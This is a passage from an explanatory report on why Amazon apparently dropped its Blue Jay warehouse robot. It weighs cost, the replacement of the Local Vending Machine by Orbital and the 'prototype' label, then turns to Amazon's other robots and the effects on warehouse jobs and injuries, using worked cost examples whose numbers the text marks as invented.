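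Ladd's sources are unnamed, and Amazon did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Several of the sources were employees who had just learned they were losing their jobs. They may know the project well, but they may also judge it harshly. Few employees see the full accounts of a five-year program, and the $612 million figure has no second source. Business Insider's later report supports the central claim that Orbital is replacing the LVM, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

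It is also unclear what the money paid for. The wording covers an effort to build "an automated system", which could mean the LVM, Orbital or everything Amazon tried along the way, so the figure can't be treated as the price of Blue Jay. Spread evenly, it comes to about $122 million a year, which is a lot for a single machine but little compared with the $200 billion of capital spending Amazon forecast for 2026.

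Ladd calls the LVM Amazon's version of a micro-fulfillment center, while Business Insider's sources describe it as a same-day warehouse model. Both could be right if the LVM was a dense picking machine that filled most of a same-day building, but the difference shows how little outsiders know about it.

### Shops, AutoStore and the wait for 2027

The plan to put Orbital in shops may already have changed. In January, Ladd expected Amazon to keep using systems from AutoStore, a supplier whose robots drive across the top of a dense grid of bins, until Orbital was ready. In February, Ladd wrote that Amazon had originally wanted Orbital to replace AutoStore but that those plans appeared to have changed, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon preps Integrations launch to self-install AutoStore systems beginning next year* (2026). Amazon reportedly now planned to put an AutoStore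 system in a new Whole Foods shop in Frisco, Texas, and to start installing the systems itself in 2027. These claims again rest on unnamed sources, and neither company responded to the outlet.

Amazon could still put Orbital behind Whole Foods shops later. It clearly wants automation there, since it had earlier announced that it was building a first automated micro-fulfillment center for Whole Foods customers. But a system that already works in other companies' warehouses is further along than one that has yet to open anywhere.

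AutoStore is also part of Project Kobe, Amazon's plan for very large shops with robotic warehouses inside. Drecksler reports that each shop would cover 225,000 square feet and carry about 250,000 products, with the first due to open in Orland Park, Illinois, in late 2027. Ladd, who claims to have first reported the plan in 2025, puts the automated part at 50,000 square feet, or about 22% of the building. Residents of Orland Park objected that the project looked like a warehouse, and Amazon declined to tell Retail Brew (2026) how much of the space it would use for distribution.

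Filling orders in these shops would cost about 12% more than in the existing same-day network, according to projections Drecksler describes. If that is right, same-day sites remain cheaper for ordinary online orders, and shops make sense mainly where they bring in extra customers or fresh food. Amazon's shops are also a small part of its retail business. James (2026) reported in *Amazon CEO says retail business is being slept on* that their sales were $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $68.5 billion for the online store. Most of the value of a new warehouse system would therefore have to come from the same-day sites.

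No further news of Orbital appears to have become public between February and early December 2026. In August, *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) described a leaked internal document on Project Tetromino, a later plan to automate Amazon's buildings, but that plan concerns delivery stations, where parcels arrive already packed. The lack of news is weak evidence about whether Orbital is still going ahead, because Amazon rarely uses its internal project names in public, and a site due in 2027 at the earliest could be under construction without anyone outside the company knowing what will go inside.

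## Why did Amazon stop using Blue Jay?

Amazon has never given a specific reason. Unnamed sources told Business Insider that Blue Jay was expensive and hard to build and install, and that Amazon was giving up the warehouse design it belonged to. Amazon's spokesperson, Terrence Clark, said only that the robot was a prototype and that its technology was moving to other projects. These accounts are compatible, and the most likely explanation is that once Amazon changed its warehouse plans, it had little reason to keep paying for an expensive prototype.

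### Cost and difficulty

According to Jacobs, people briefed on the project said Blue Jay was expensive to manufacture and complex to install, mainly because it was mounted on the ceiling. This is believable because overhead mounts are demanding, and it fits the reported plan to stand Flex Cell on the floor.

Some outlets go further than that. heise online reports "problems during operation", and BGR writes that the robot fitted poorly into warehouse workflows. Neither quotes a source describing a malfunction. Both descriptions are probably loose versions of what TechRepublic calls "implementation challenges", especially since heise online's English text is a translation of a German article about an English one. The difference matters because a robot that is hard to install may work well once it is in place.

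None of the reports gives a figure for the cost, so it is unclear whether "costly" refers only to the first robots or also to Blue Jay built in larger numbers. The first copy of almost any machine is expensive because engineers order parts in small numbers, assemble much of it by hand and fix mistakes on site. The price might have fallen a lot if Amazon had ordered a hundred. If Blue Jay would still have been too expensive at that scale, Amazon had a good reason to stop.

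High parts prices alone would not explain why Amazon praised the robot in October and dropped it in January, since its engineers must have known roughly what the arms cost before they built it. Problems with manufacturing and installation are more likely to surface late. Brady told Inside Retail that simulation had let his team check whether Blue Jay's overall design was valid, but that things that happen in a simulation don't necessarily happen in the real world. A physics simulation can show whether an arm reaches a container without hitting the arm next to it, but it is much less useful for predicting how many days a crew will need to hang and align the arms in a real building.

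### What it costs to handle one item

Whether a warehouse robot is too expensive depends on how much work it does for the money. A simple measure is

cost per item = (yearly capital cost + upkeep + human help) / items handled per year,

where the yearly capital cost is the price of building and installing the machine divided by the number of years it stays in use. Amazon has published none of these figures for Blue Jay, so the numbers below are invented.

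Suppose a station handles 800 items an hour for 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, which is 4.8 million items a year. If it costs $1.25 million to build and install and lasts five years, that is $250,000 a year. Upkeep adds $100,000. Workers have to help with 2% of the items, at a minute each and about $31 an hour, which adds another $50,000. The total is $400,000 a year, or about 8 cents an item.

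Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Case | Yearly cost | Items per year | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $400,000 | 4.8 million | 8.3 cents |
| Workers help with 10% of items | $600,000 | 4.8 million | 12.5 cents |
| Building and installing cost twice as much | $650,000 | 4.8 million | 13.5 cents |
| Amazon scraps the station after two years | $775,000 | 4.8 million | 16.1 cents |
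| The station runs half the time | $400,000 | 2.4 million | 16.7 cents |

Halving the running time nearly doubles the cost per item, because Amazon pays for the machine whether it runs or not and saves only the labor of dealing with dropped products. A robot at a same-day site could easily sit idle for long periods, because orders bunch up before a few daily deadlines. Engineers are also likely to stop a test machine while they change it, so its cost per item during a trial is a poor guide to the cost for later copies.

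These costs need to be compared with the cost of people doing the same work. GeekWire reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Amazon could save up to $10 billion a year by avoiding 160,000 warehouse hires. That is up to $62,500 per worker, or about $31 an hour over 2,000 hours. The people working alongside Vulcan stowed 243 items an hour, so at $31 an hour each stow costs about 13 cents. The invented station would be cheaper than a person at 8 cents per stow and more expensive at 17 cents.

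This rough comparison probably underestimates the robot's value. Blue Jay also picked and consolidated items, so an item could pass through the station more than once and save labor each time. The floor space it freed would also have been worth something. Still, a robot that is expected to be profitable can lose money if it costs twice as much as planned to install or sits idle half the day.

The public figures on Amazon's savings cover much more than Blue Jay, so nobody can work out from them what the robot had to achieve. Fortune reported in 2024 that the business case for more automation included expectations of 25% faster order processing and 25% lower costs. The leaked target of about 30 cents saved per item, which BGR also mentions, covers automation across the company.

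### The end of the Local Vending Machine

The other reason the sources gave was that Amazon was replacing the LVM, which Blue Jay had to fit inside, with Orbital. This explains the timing better than cost does. Retail Technology Innovation Hub published Ladd's statement that Amazon had cancelled the LVM in the last week of January, the same month Blue Jay reportedly ended. The change would also have left Blue Jay without a building to work in, even if nothing was wrong with the robot.

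Losing the LVM would also have raised Blue Jay's cost per item. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Amazon still needed to spend $50 million on engineering before Blue Jay was ready for wide use. That would add about 1 cent to the cost of each item if Amazon ran 200 stations for five years each, but about 21 cents if it ran only ten. Blue Jay could therefore have been affordable in a large LVM program and far too expensive without one, even if the machine's price never changed.

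This explanation has some problems. Amazon had presented Blue Jay as being for its same-day sites in general, and most of those are probably not LVMs. If the robot could have worked in them, Amazon need not have dropped it when the LVM ended. Presumably Amazon decided that adapting it would cost too much or take too long, in which case cost was part of the reason after all.

Orbital's first site is not due before 2027, so Blue Jay could have kept working in South Carolina for at least another year. Amazon would probably have kept a finished robot that was cheap to run. But Blue Jay was a test machine that tied up engineers Amazon could use elsewhere, and further testing would have taught them about a layout the company no longer wanted.

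Blue Jay's cost could also have helped end the LVM, since an expensive robot at the center of the design would have added to the spending that Ladd's source complained about. Amazon was cutting costs well beyond robotics, and in the week of Ladd's post it confirmed 16,000 job cuts across the company. A general review of spending may have determined when Blue Jay ended, even if the project's problems were older.

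### From "concept to production" to "prototype"

Clark said Blue Jay was a prototype, but that doesn't explain why Amazon stopped using it but made other prototypes permanent. Sparrow, for example, was also once a new system on trial, and Amazon kept using it.

Calling Blue Jay a prototype seems to conflict with Amazon's October 2025 statement that the robot had gone "from concept to production in just over a year". The two descriptions are consistent if "production" has its software meaning, a live system that customers depend on, rather than its manufacturing meaning, making a product in quantity. Amazon used the software meaning when it wrote that Blue Jay was "being tested in production". In that sense, "concept to production" means only that Amazon took about a year to get from an idea to a machine handling real goods, which a prototype can do.

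Few readers would have understood it that way, because Amazon compared the figure with the development times of its established robots. That comparison is fair only if Amazon also timed those robots to their first live test, and it didn't say whether it had. The Jakarta Post's *Amazon uses AI to make robots better warehouse workers* (2025) quotes Brady telling the audience to "expect more rapid development cycles like this". The record was for reaching a trial quickly, unless the robot was finished and Amazon chose the word "prototype" afterwards.

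Amazon was just as confident in its forecast. It wrote that Blue Jay "will serve as a core technology" for its same-day sites over time, and didn't make this conditional on the test results. In a summary of the event, Amazon also listed Blue Jay among systems helping employees "in fulfillment centers across the U.S.", although the only location it gave for the robot was South Carolina. After the event, some reporters expected a huge rollout. SiliconANGLE wrote that Blue Jay would reach "thousands" of sub-same-day sites, but Amazon had only 79 such sites four months later.

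In Amazon's defense, it never hid the test, which Automated Warehouse reported under the headline *Amazon testing Blue Jay robot to simplify warehouse operations*. When Brady said the systems "are not experiments," he may have meant that they were built for practical use. According to GeekWire, he was addressing front-line employees and went on to promise safer and more rewarding work. But he was talking about both Blue Jay and Project Eluna, which were still on trial, and Amazon's own announcement described Eluna as about to begin a pilot in Tennessee.

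"Prototype" is therefore a reasonable description of a machine at a single site, and it is more accurate than much of what Amazon said in October. Amazon deserves more criticism for those earlier statements than for later calling Blue Jay a prototype.

### How Amazon tests its robots

An Amazon post that appears to date from 2023 describes how the company usually introduces robots. Amazon first tries a robot on one small process path (a route that goods follow through a building) at a chosen site and watches how it works alongside employees. If the robot does well, Amazon tries it on another path in the same building, then extends it to more and more facilities. It collects comments from workers throughout.

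Robin got far along this route. In 2022 it sorted 1 billion packages, an eighth of all the orders Amazon delivered worldwide. Amazon named only one state and one facility for Blue Jay's test, so the robot had reached only the first step or perhaps the second. Association for Advancing Automation's *Amazon Blue Jay Robot* reported that Blue Jay would help expand very fast deliveries in the region, which suggests that Amazon expected it to do useful work during the trial.

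Testing in stages lets a company find problems before it has paid for many copies. On this view, the method worked as intended when Amazon dropped Blue Jay after one site, and Clark's remark that Amazon is always experimenting is fair.

The method suits some robots better than others, though. Amazon says in the same post that it once tested a few robots in a corner of one building, which is easy with small wheeled machines that staff can drive away afterwards. Blue Jay needed an overhead support and replaced three stations, so even the smallest useful trial required substantial construction. Any trouble with installation would have appeared at the first site, before Amazon could judge how well the robot worked over time.

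Amazon doesn't publish how many robots fail at each step, and the only requirement it gives for moving to the next step is that a robot "works well". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Blue Jay missed a target or Amazon ended the trial before the robot could meet one. Amazon was franker about unfinished work in the 2023 post, where it wrote "we have lots of work to do" about a trial near Nashville that paired Cardinal with Proteus, a mobile robot. Its October announcement of Blue Jay contained no such warning.

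### How all three explanations could be true

One plausible sequence fits everything that Amazon and the sources have said. Amazon designed Blue Jay for the LVM and built at least one robot. It found that each copy would be expensive and slow to install, which also made the LVM less attractive. Amazon then chose a modular warehouse design, which left few sites over which to spread Blue Jay's remaining development costs. The company ended the trial while only one site depended on the robot, and moved the useful parts to other projects. In that case, people involved could blame either cost or the change of warehouse, depending on their role, and Amazon could truthfully call Blue Jay a prototype.

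This explanation is a reconstruction, and internal records could disprove it. The most useful record would be the date Amazon decided against the LVM. If that was before 22 October, Amazon had already rejected the system Blue Jay was intended for when it presented the robot, and anything the South Carolina test later revealed about cost can't have been the original reason. If the decision followed a review of Blue Jay's problems, cost was probably the original reason.

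Purchase orders would help settle whether Blue Jay was a "prototype". If Amazon had ordered parts for, say, twenty more stations, it was treating the robot as a product, even if it later said otherwise. If the test plan had always set January as the end of the trial, Clark's account would explain most of what happened. Comparing the estimated price of the hundredth station with Amazon's target price would show whether the robot was too expensive in the long run or only at the start.

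Flex Cell may eventually provide some public evidence of why Amazon stopped using Blue Jay. If it uses Blue Jay's arms and grippers on a floor stand, the overhead mount was probably the main problem. If Amazon keeps only the software, the cost of the hardware becomes a more likely cause. Clark's phrase "nearly all of the technologies" suggests the mount was the problem, provided that those technologies include the arms.

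## What became of the staff and the technology, and which robots has Amazon backed since?

Business Insider's unnamed sources said many of Blue Jay's staff moved to other robot projects. Amazon then cut at least 100 jobs in its robotics unit in March 2026, and it is unclear whether any of those jobs were held by former Blue Jay staff. The company says it will keep using the technology but hasn't named a machine that uses it. The new robots it showed in 2026 mostly do simpler work, such as moving carts and lifting standard plastic bins.

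### Reassignment and the March job cuts

News outlets differ on how many people moved. Jacobs writes that "several" employees went to other robotics programs, while TechRepublic says "many". TechRadar reports that the project's employees are going to programs that use Blue Jay's core technology, which seems to mean all of them. None of the three gives the team's size. If TechRadar is right about where people went, the moves lend some support to Amazon's claim that it is reusing the technology, since engineers who know a system can most easily adapt it for another machine.

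On 3 March 2026, two weeks after the news about Blue Jay came out, Amazon confirmed layoffs across its robotics unit. Amazon gave no number, but Bensinger, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that at least 100 white-collar jobs were affected. The cuts were small compared with the roughly 30,000 corporate jobs Amazon had eliminated since October, but it is hard to judge what share of the robotics unit was cut without knowing the unit's size.

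Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of Amazon Robotics, told employees that the changes were "difficult but necessary" and that robots remained a "strategic priority", according to Thubron. Amazon did not close the division, although Thubron and Bensinger both describe it as "axed". Dresser was presenting new robots three months later.

Both articles mention Blue Jay's cancellation alongside the layoffs, but neither reports that Blue Jay staff lost their jobs. Amazon had reportedly just found them new work, which might have protected them, though being new to their teams might also have made them more likely to be laid off.

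### What Amazon could carry over

Amazon's written statement about reuse is weaker than Clark's remark that "nearly all of the technologies" would carry over. In its February update, Amazon (2025) promised only that "the underlying technology used to develop the program" would continue to support employees. Taken literally, that could mean only the digital twins and other design tools, and no part of the robot itself, though Amazon may not have chosen the words so carefully.

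Some of the technology was also older than Blue Jay. In the same announcement, Amazon said that data and experience from its existing robots had sped up Blue Jay's development. Anything Blue Jay borrowed from Robin or Sparrow would have stayed in use anyway, so counting it as "carried over" understates what Amazon lost by cancelling the robot.

The assessment below of which parts Amazon could reuse is an inference from how similar robots work:

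| Part of Blue Jay | Likely to be reusable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vision software | Yes | The products stay the same, though new camera positions may require retraining |
| Grip selection | Yes | It depends mainly on the product and the gripper |
| Suction grippers | Yes | They can be attached to other arms |
| Arms | Probably | A standard industrial arm can often stand or hang, but a custom one may need changes |
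| Coordination software | Partly | The general method can move to another machine, but only one where several arms share a space |
| Stored paths and camera alignment | No | They fit one particular layout |
| Overhead structure | No, apart from some components | Amazon built it for a ceiling-mounted station |

Robin offers some evidence that grip selection can work on different hardware, since its stations vary in their arms and suction tools, according to a 2026 analysis by the technology site btw.media. Amazon tested six ways of ranking grips across the fleet, with about 1.16 million picks for each. The best learned method succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for a simple rule that favored central picks, so it had almost a fifth fewer failures. But all these stations did the same job, and moving software from Blue Jay to a robot with a different job would be harder.

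Amazon could keep most of Blue Jay's technologies and still lose much of what it spent building the robot, because the parts that are easiest to reuse may not be the most expensive. Copying software costs almost nothing, but a new station needs new steel, motors and installation work.

### Flex Cell

Flex Cell is the only planned machine that the reports link to Blue Jay by name. According to Jacobs, Amazon plans to build it with some of Blue Jay's technology and mount it on the floor. That is a narrower claim than "nearly all", although the rest could be going to other projects.

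The reports do not say how many arms Flex Cell would have, which tasks it would do or when it would be ready. In robotics, a cell is a workstation built around one or more robots, often with its own safety barriers, so the name suggests a self-contained station that Amazon could rearrange or move between buildings. That would suit Orbital's modular design. If Flex Cell has only one arm, it would have little use for the software that kept Blue Jay's arms from colliding.

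Amazon did not mention Flex Cell when it presented its robot plans in June 2026, and btw.media's analysis does not list it among the company's robots. Amazon could still be testing it in a lab or in a warehouse under another name.

### Machines in use, in testing and on paper

In 2026, Amazon's robot projects were at very different stages:

| Machine or project | In use or testing | Planned |
|---|---|---|
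| Mobile robots that carry shelves | Most of a fleet of over one million robots | |
| Original Proteus | In use at 25 US fulfillment centers | |
| New Proteus | Testing in Amazon's labs | Europe in the first half of 2027 |
| STARK | First tested in Barcelona | 15 European sites by 2027 |
| Vulcan | In use in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany | More sites, with wider use in 2027 |
| Flex Cell | Nothing reported | No date reported |
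| Project Tetromino | Nothing reported | First site in 2028, according to a leaked document |

Amazon's fleet passed one million robots in June 2025, with a delivery to a fulfillment center in Japan. Few of the robots resemble Blue Jay. In an October 2026 interview with Ars Technica, Dresser said that most of them move things and that only thousands are arms that grip products or packages. Arms therefore make up less than 1% of the fleet. Many are probably Robins, which handle sealed packages, so even fewer handle loose products. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) retells the interview in Chinese.

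GeekWire reported in August that Amazon nevertheless planned to more than double its fleet of robotic arms during 2026. Amazon did not break the increase down by model, so it is unclear how many of the new arms will handle loose products.

Amazon also says robots play a role in 75% of customer orders. As btw.media points out, that figure includes orders where a robot only brought the shelf and a person picked, checked and packed everything.

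Hercules, a shelf-carrying robot, shows why such robots spread so much faster than robotic arms. 虎嗅网 reports that its designers halved the number of parts compared with the previous model, making it easier to build and maintain. They also made it about 10 centimeters lower, leaving more room for goods. In 2017, Amazon put Hercules into six European buildings within three months, whereas Blue Jay was reportedly hard to build and deploy.

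### The warehouse in Kent

Amazon already uses this simpler equipment at its fulfillment center in Kent, Washington. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, describes a visit to the site, where Hercules robots and automated packaging machines work alongside employees. The building can handle more than 1 million items a day, though the actual volume may be lower. Stroh also gives the figure as 1 million parcels, which would be more work because one parcel can hold several items.

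A building that took in a million items a day would need more than 220 Vulcan stations for stowing alone, based on the robot's March 2025 rate of about 4,500 items per station in a 20-hour day. It would also need people for everything Vulcan cannot handle. Amazon can automate the transport in such a building long before it has enough robotic arms to replace the people at the shelves.

### How widely Amazon uses Vulcan

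Among the robots Amazon still promotes, Vulcan is the most similar to Blue Jay because it also picks and stows loose products. Its use has grown slowly. Amazon began with six robots in Spokane and then planned a larger test there. *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) lists 30 robots for that test, while btw.media reports 30 more, which would make 36 if the first six stayed.

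In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon would install Vulcan more widely in the United States and Germany in 2026, before a global rollout. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* named Spokane and Hamburg as the only locations then. In June 2026, Amazon still named only those two and did not give the number of robots. It said that Vulcan would support "a growing number of sites", and FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* also described further installations as planned.

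By October, according to 虎嗅网, Amazon expected to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027. The main expansion may have been delayed by a year, unless Amazon added sites in 2026 without naming them. TechRadar writes that Vulcan also works in same-day delivery centers, but Amazon's June announcement doesn't mention any. If Vulcan were already common there, Amazon would have less need for a successor to Blue Jay.

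A trial of Vulcan's picking system suggests one reason for caution. Between January and March 2025, the warehouse's software assigned it 6,561 requests for products:

| What happened to the request | Number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took the product out successfully | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| The robot tried to take it out but failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| The robot did not try to take it out | 1,404 | 21.4% |

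Amazon's published success rate of 90.9% counts only the requests in which the robot tried to take the product out. It fairly measures the robot's skill, and declining a risky pick can prevent damage. But a warehouse manager also needs to know how much work is left for people. In this trial, it was more than a quarter of the requests. When the robot can't pick a product, the whole shelf may have to travel to another station for a person to pick it. 虎嗅网 notes that these extra trips can add to congestion on the warehouse floor.

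The trial used only one or two machines for about six hours each weekday, and Amazon may have improved the system since. The company has not published comparable figures for 2026.

### The new Proteus and STARK

Amazon presented its next robots on 4 June 2026 at Delivering the Future, the annual event where it had unveiled Blue Jay. BNN Bloomberg reported that the 2026 event took place at a fulfillment center in Dartford, east of London.

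The original Proteus moves carts weighing up to almost 400 kilograms, but only around the loading docks. Amazon says the new version will work anywhere in a fulfillment center or delivery site where goods need moving. Employees will be able to give it instructions in everyday language, such as to take the full carts to a particular dock, and its software will work out the priority, route and timing.

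The language feature makes the new Proteus easier to direct, but doesn't enable it to grasp items. It still moves carts and containers, so Blue Jay's grippers and grip selection would be of little use to it. Amazon has not published how often the robot misunderstands instructions or when it asks for confirmation. A misunderstanding could send a whole cart of parcels to the wrong truck.

Amazon was clearer about the new Proteus's progress than it had been about Blue Jay's. It said the robot was still in its labs and gave a six-month window for the first deployment in Europe. It also gave a fairly precise figure for the older model, 25 sites, although The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) gives 24.

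STARK has an arm, but its task is much narrower than Blue Jay's was. It lifts full totes from a conveyor and places them on carts, which spares workers repeated heavy lifting. According to The Robot Report, the arm is a CRX-30iA, made by the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, and it limits its own force so that it can work near people. Buying an existing arm avoids some of the manufacturing problems that Blue Jay reportedly had.

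STARK handles totes, so it does not have to work out how to grip a shampoo bottle or a phone charger. That makes it less like Blue Jay than a caption in Amazon's announcement suggests by presenting it as able to "handle individual objects with precision". Fitting the arm safely into each work area is likely to be the hard part of adding more sites, but a single arm beside a conveyor needs far less construction than several hanging from a ceiling.

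The new robots are part of Amazon's plan to invest more than €10 billion in its European fulfillment centers over the next few years. Amazon says the money is for expanding and modernizing the whole operation, although FreightWaves' headline says robots "drive" the investment. Amazon did not say how much would go to robots.

### Project Tetromino

Project Tetromino is much less certain than the machines Amazon showed in June. In August 2026, Business Insider reported on a leaked planning document that described "fully automated" delivery stations. According to GeekWire, delivery stations are still mostly manual, and workers often sort parcels, bag them and prepare them for drivers by hand.

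The document reportedly projected a first site in 2028 costing $103 million, five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030. It also projected that a site could process packages 2.5 times faster than current stations. Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told GeekWire that the details were "inaccurate" and didn't reflect current plans, but he also described the project as one of many early-stage concepts the company evaluates. Amazon therefore appears to have considered the idea without committing to these dates or costs.

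Some of the technology might come from Boxbot, a California startup that stores parcels in trays and releases them in the order needed to load a vehicle. Boxbot says its process is up to ten times faster than manual methods. This is consistent with the document's figure of 2.5, because making one step ten times faster speeds up the whole building by less. Boxbot's chief executive would not discuss specific customers, so the company hasn't confirmed any work for Amazon.

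At a center in Dortmund, Germany, Amazon is already testing less ambitious equipment for delivery stations, including machines that unload, sort and scan packages. One system there, ZancaSort, brings packages to workers.

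## What does the cancellation change for warehouse workers?

The cancellation probably changes very little for warehouse workers in the short run. Blue Jay worked at one site, and Amazon plans to grow without adding staff mainly by using other machines, some of which have already reduced the number of people a same-day site needs. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether Blue Jay would have made the work safer. In Amazon warehouses with earlier robots, researchers found fewer injuries that kept people off work but many more injuries that did not.

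### The leaked automation plan

On 21 October 2025, the day before Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, The New York Times described internal Amazon strategy documents. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the Times report, Amazon aimed to automate 75% of its operations. It expected robots to let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. heise online's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots* puts the total saving at $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027.

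According to Gizmodo, executives told Amazon's board in 2024 that automation could keep US headcount steady while sales doubled by 2033. That could eliminate the need for more than 600,000 hires.

This 75% is different from the share of item types that Blue Jay could handle. It is also different from the 75% of deliveries that already involve robots, a figure that Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* mentions alongside the leaked plan.

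The projected savings look like the wages Amazon would avoid paying. If the number of avoided hires rises evenly from zero at the start of 2025 to 160,000 at the end of 2027, Amazon would avoid paying for 240,000 years of work, and the projected $12.6 billion in savings comes to $52,500 per year of work. Amazon says its full-time operations employees earn an average base wage of more than $23 an hour, or more than $30 including benefits, which is roughly $46,000 to $60,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Because the savings fall within that range, the leaked total may leave out much of what the robots cost.

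In a statement quoted by The Blaze, Amazon replied that leaked documents "often paint an incomplete and misleading picture of our plans". This is a fair warning, since one team's target can be far more ambitious than anything the company has agreed to fund. But Amazon does not dispute any particular number in the quoted sentence.

Amazon also pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season. This doesn't contradict the documents either, because a company can hire that many people for a busy period without its workforce being any larger a year later.

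### Not hiring people and dismissing them

Amazon reportedly planned to keep its United States workforce at about its current size, almost 1.2 million people, while selling twice as much. Many headlines described this as a plan to "replace" 600,000 workers, which makes it sound like mass dismissals.

A warehouse can also reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, because so many people quit. A worker at a same-day site told Phenomenal World that about 40% of their co-workers quit within roughly eight months. At that rate, a site with 400 employees would lose 160 of them in eight months if it stopped hiring, and would have to hire 20 people a month to keep the number steady. This is one person's estimate for one building, but even at a quarter of that rate, a site that stopped hiring would lose the same share of its staff in little more than three years.

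Current Amazon workers are much better off if the company hires fewer people instead of laying workers off, because they keep their wages and can leave when it suits them. Much of the harm falls on people who would have applied later, especially in towns with few other large employers. That harm is hard to see because nobody gets a dismissal notice. Current workers may still see their tasks change or find fewer openings when they want to transfer.

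The 600,000 figure is also uncertain. If each sale needed as much labor in 2033 as it does now, doubling sales would take about 1.2 million more workers. Amazon's planners must have expected labor per sale to fall even without the new robots, or they counted only some of the jobs. They were comparing the plan with a future without those robots, which will not happen, so nobody will be able to check the figure.

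In November, an Amazon robotics official disputed the idea of nearly empty warehouses, telling Fortune (2025) that a heavily automated building could still have a thousand or more employees. By his account, more robots would let the building process more orders, leaving people more errors and unusual cases to sort out, and would also create better-paid maintenance jobs. This is plausible and compatible with the leaked plan, because a building that doubles its output with the same thousand workers avoids hiring a thousand more.

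### How much of the plan depended on Blue Jay

Blue Jay could have accounted for only a small share of the 160,000 avoided hires in the 2027 target. The Phenomenal World article gives an average of about 400 employees per same-day site in 2024, and stowers and pickers make up about 30% of the workforce at the newest sites. If the 79 sites open in February 2026 all followed that pattern, they would have about 9,500 stowers and pickers in total. Replacing all of them would have met only 6% of the target, or 12% if Amazon doubled the number of sites by 2027.

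Even those percentages are far too high. Blue Jay could handle only three quarters of item types, people would have had to deal with its failures, and Amazon had the robot at only one site two years before the deadline. The board presentation was also in 2024, when Blue Jay was at most an early concept.

Amazon had plenty of other warehouse equipment besides Blue Jay. In 2024 it opened a fulfillment center in Shreveport, Louisiana, with eight robotics systems, which it said it planned to extend to existing buildings. Those systems can reduce hiring across a much larger network than the same-day sites.

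Stowers and pickers at same-day sites, whose work Blue Jay was meant to take over, will probably keep that work for longer than Amazon suggested in October 2025. They may still lose it later, since Amazon reportedly plans another robot with some of the same technology.

### Staffing at same-day sites before Blue Jay

Earlier automation had already changed these sites. The Phenomenal World article estimates that a third-generation site needs about 39% fewer people than a first-generation one, where workers did everything by hand. The estimate combines several sources:

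- Brad Stone, in his book *Amazon Unbound*, estimates that mobile robots made stowing and picking at least three times as efficient.
- The journalist Luis Feliz Leon reported that the system that pushes parcels toward drivers' carts cut sorting staff by about 20% at delivery stations.
- Anonymous reports put stowers and pickers at about 30% of a third-generation site's workforce, and sorters at about 14%.

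The article does not print the calculation, but working backward from 100 employees at a third-generation site gives the same result:

| Work | Third generation | Adjustment | First generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing and picking | 30 | Three times as many people | 90 |
| Sorting | 14 | Divided by 0.8 | 17.5 |
| Everything else | 56 | None | 56 |
| Total | 100 | | 163.5 |

Going from 163.5 people to 100 is a reduction of 38.8%.

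Almost all of the reduction comes from Stone's factor of three for efficiency. The cut would be 25% if the robots only doubled efficiency and 48% if they quadrupled it. If the sorting system saved no labor, the estimate would fall only to about 38%.

Other evidence suggests that three is a reasonable figure for large warehouses. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon required workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. These are quotas, so they reflect how hard Amazon pushed people as well as how much the machines helped.

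The factor may be too high for a same-day site, because mobile robots save labor mainly by sparing people the walk between shelves, and those walks are shorter in a building a quarter the size. The robots also don't help workers who fetch bulky goods in the tall aisles. If those workers make up a quarter of all stowers and pickers, the estimated cut drops to about 33%.

Some errors shift the estimate in the opposite direction, such as leaving out the machine that labels parcels, which also replaced manual work. The sorting figure comes from delivery stations and the workforce shares have no named source, so the estimate is best read as roughly a quarter to a half.

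It also assumes the same volume of goods in both buildings, so it does not directly measure how many jobs disappeared. Amazon added 33 same-day sites between 2023 and February 2026. At 400 people each, that is about 13,200 jobs, even though each site needed fewer workers than a fully manual one would have. The Independent reports a sharp fall in average staffing across Amazon's warehouses and attributes part of it to automation. But that average also drops whenever Amazon opens a small building, regardless of how many robots it has.

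### Would Blue Jay have made the work safer?

Amazon presented Blue Jay as a safety improvement because the robot would spare employees repetitive reaching and lifting. This reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Employees have fewer products to reach for when a robot stows some of them, and strains and sprains from repetitive motion, awkward postures or heavy lifting make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid).

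The South Carolina test is unlikely to have shown whether Blue Jay reduced injuries. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis of official US injury records by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reports that Amazon recorded 6.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024. At that rate, a site with 400 full-time workers would have about 24 injuries a year, or fewer than five in the ten weeks for which Blue Jay is known to have run. Only some of those workers would have been near the robot, so even if it had halved their risk, the effect would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

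The products that Blue Jay couldn't handle also affect workers' risk of injury. If ten of every 100 items are heavy or awkward and the robot takes 75 of the easy ones, people handle the other 25, including all ten difficult ones. The share of difficult items in a worker's day rises from 10% to 40%, so at the same hourly pace each person does four times as many hard lifts. The building could have fewer injuries overall even though each remaining stower faces a higher risk.

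Amazon could prevent this by rotating people between tasks or lowering the hourly target for difficult products. It did not say how it would set the pace of work around Blue Jay, and research on its earlier robots suggests that pace matters a lot.

### Injuries in warehouses with robots

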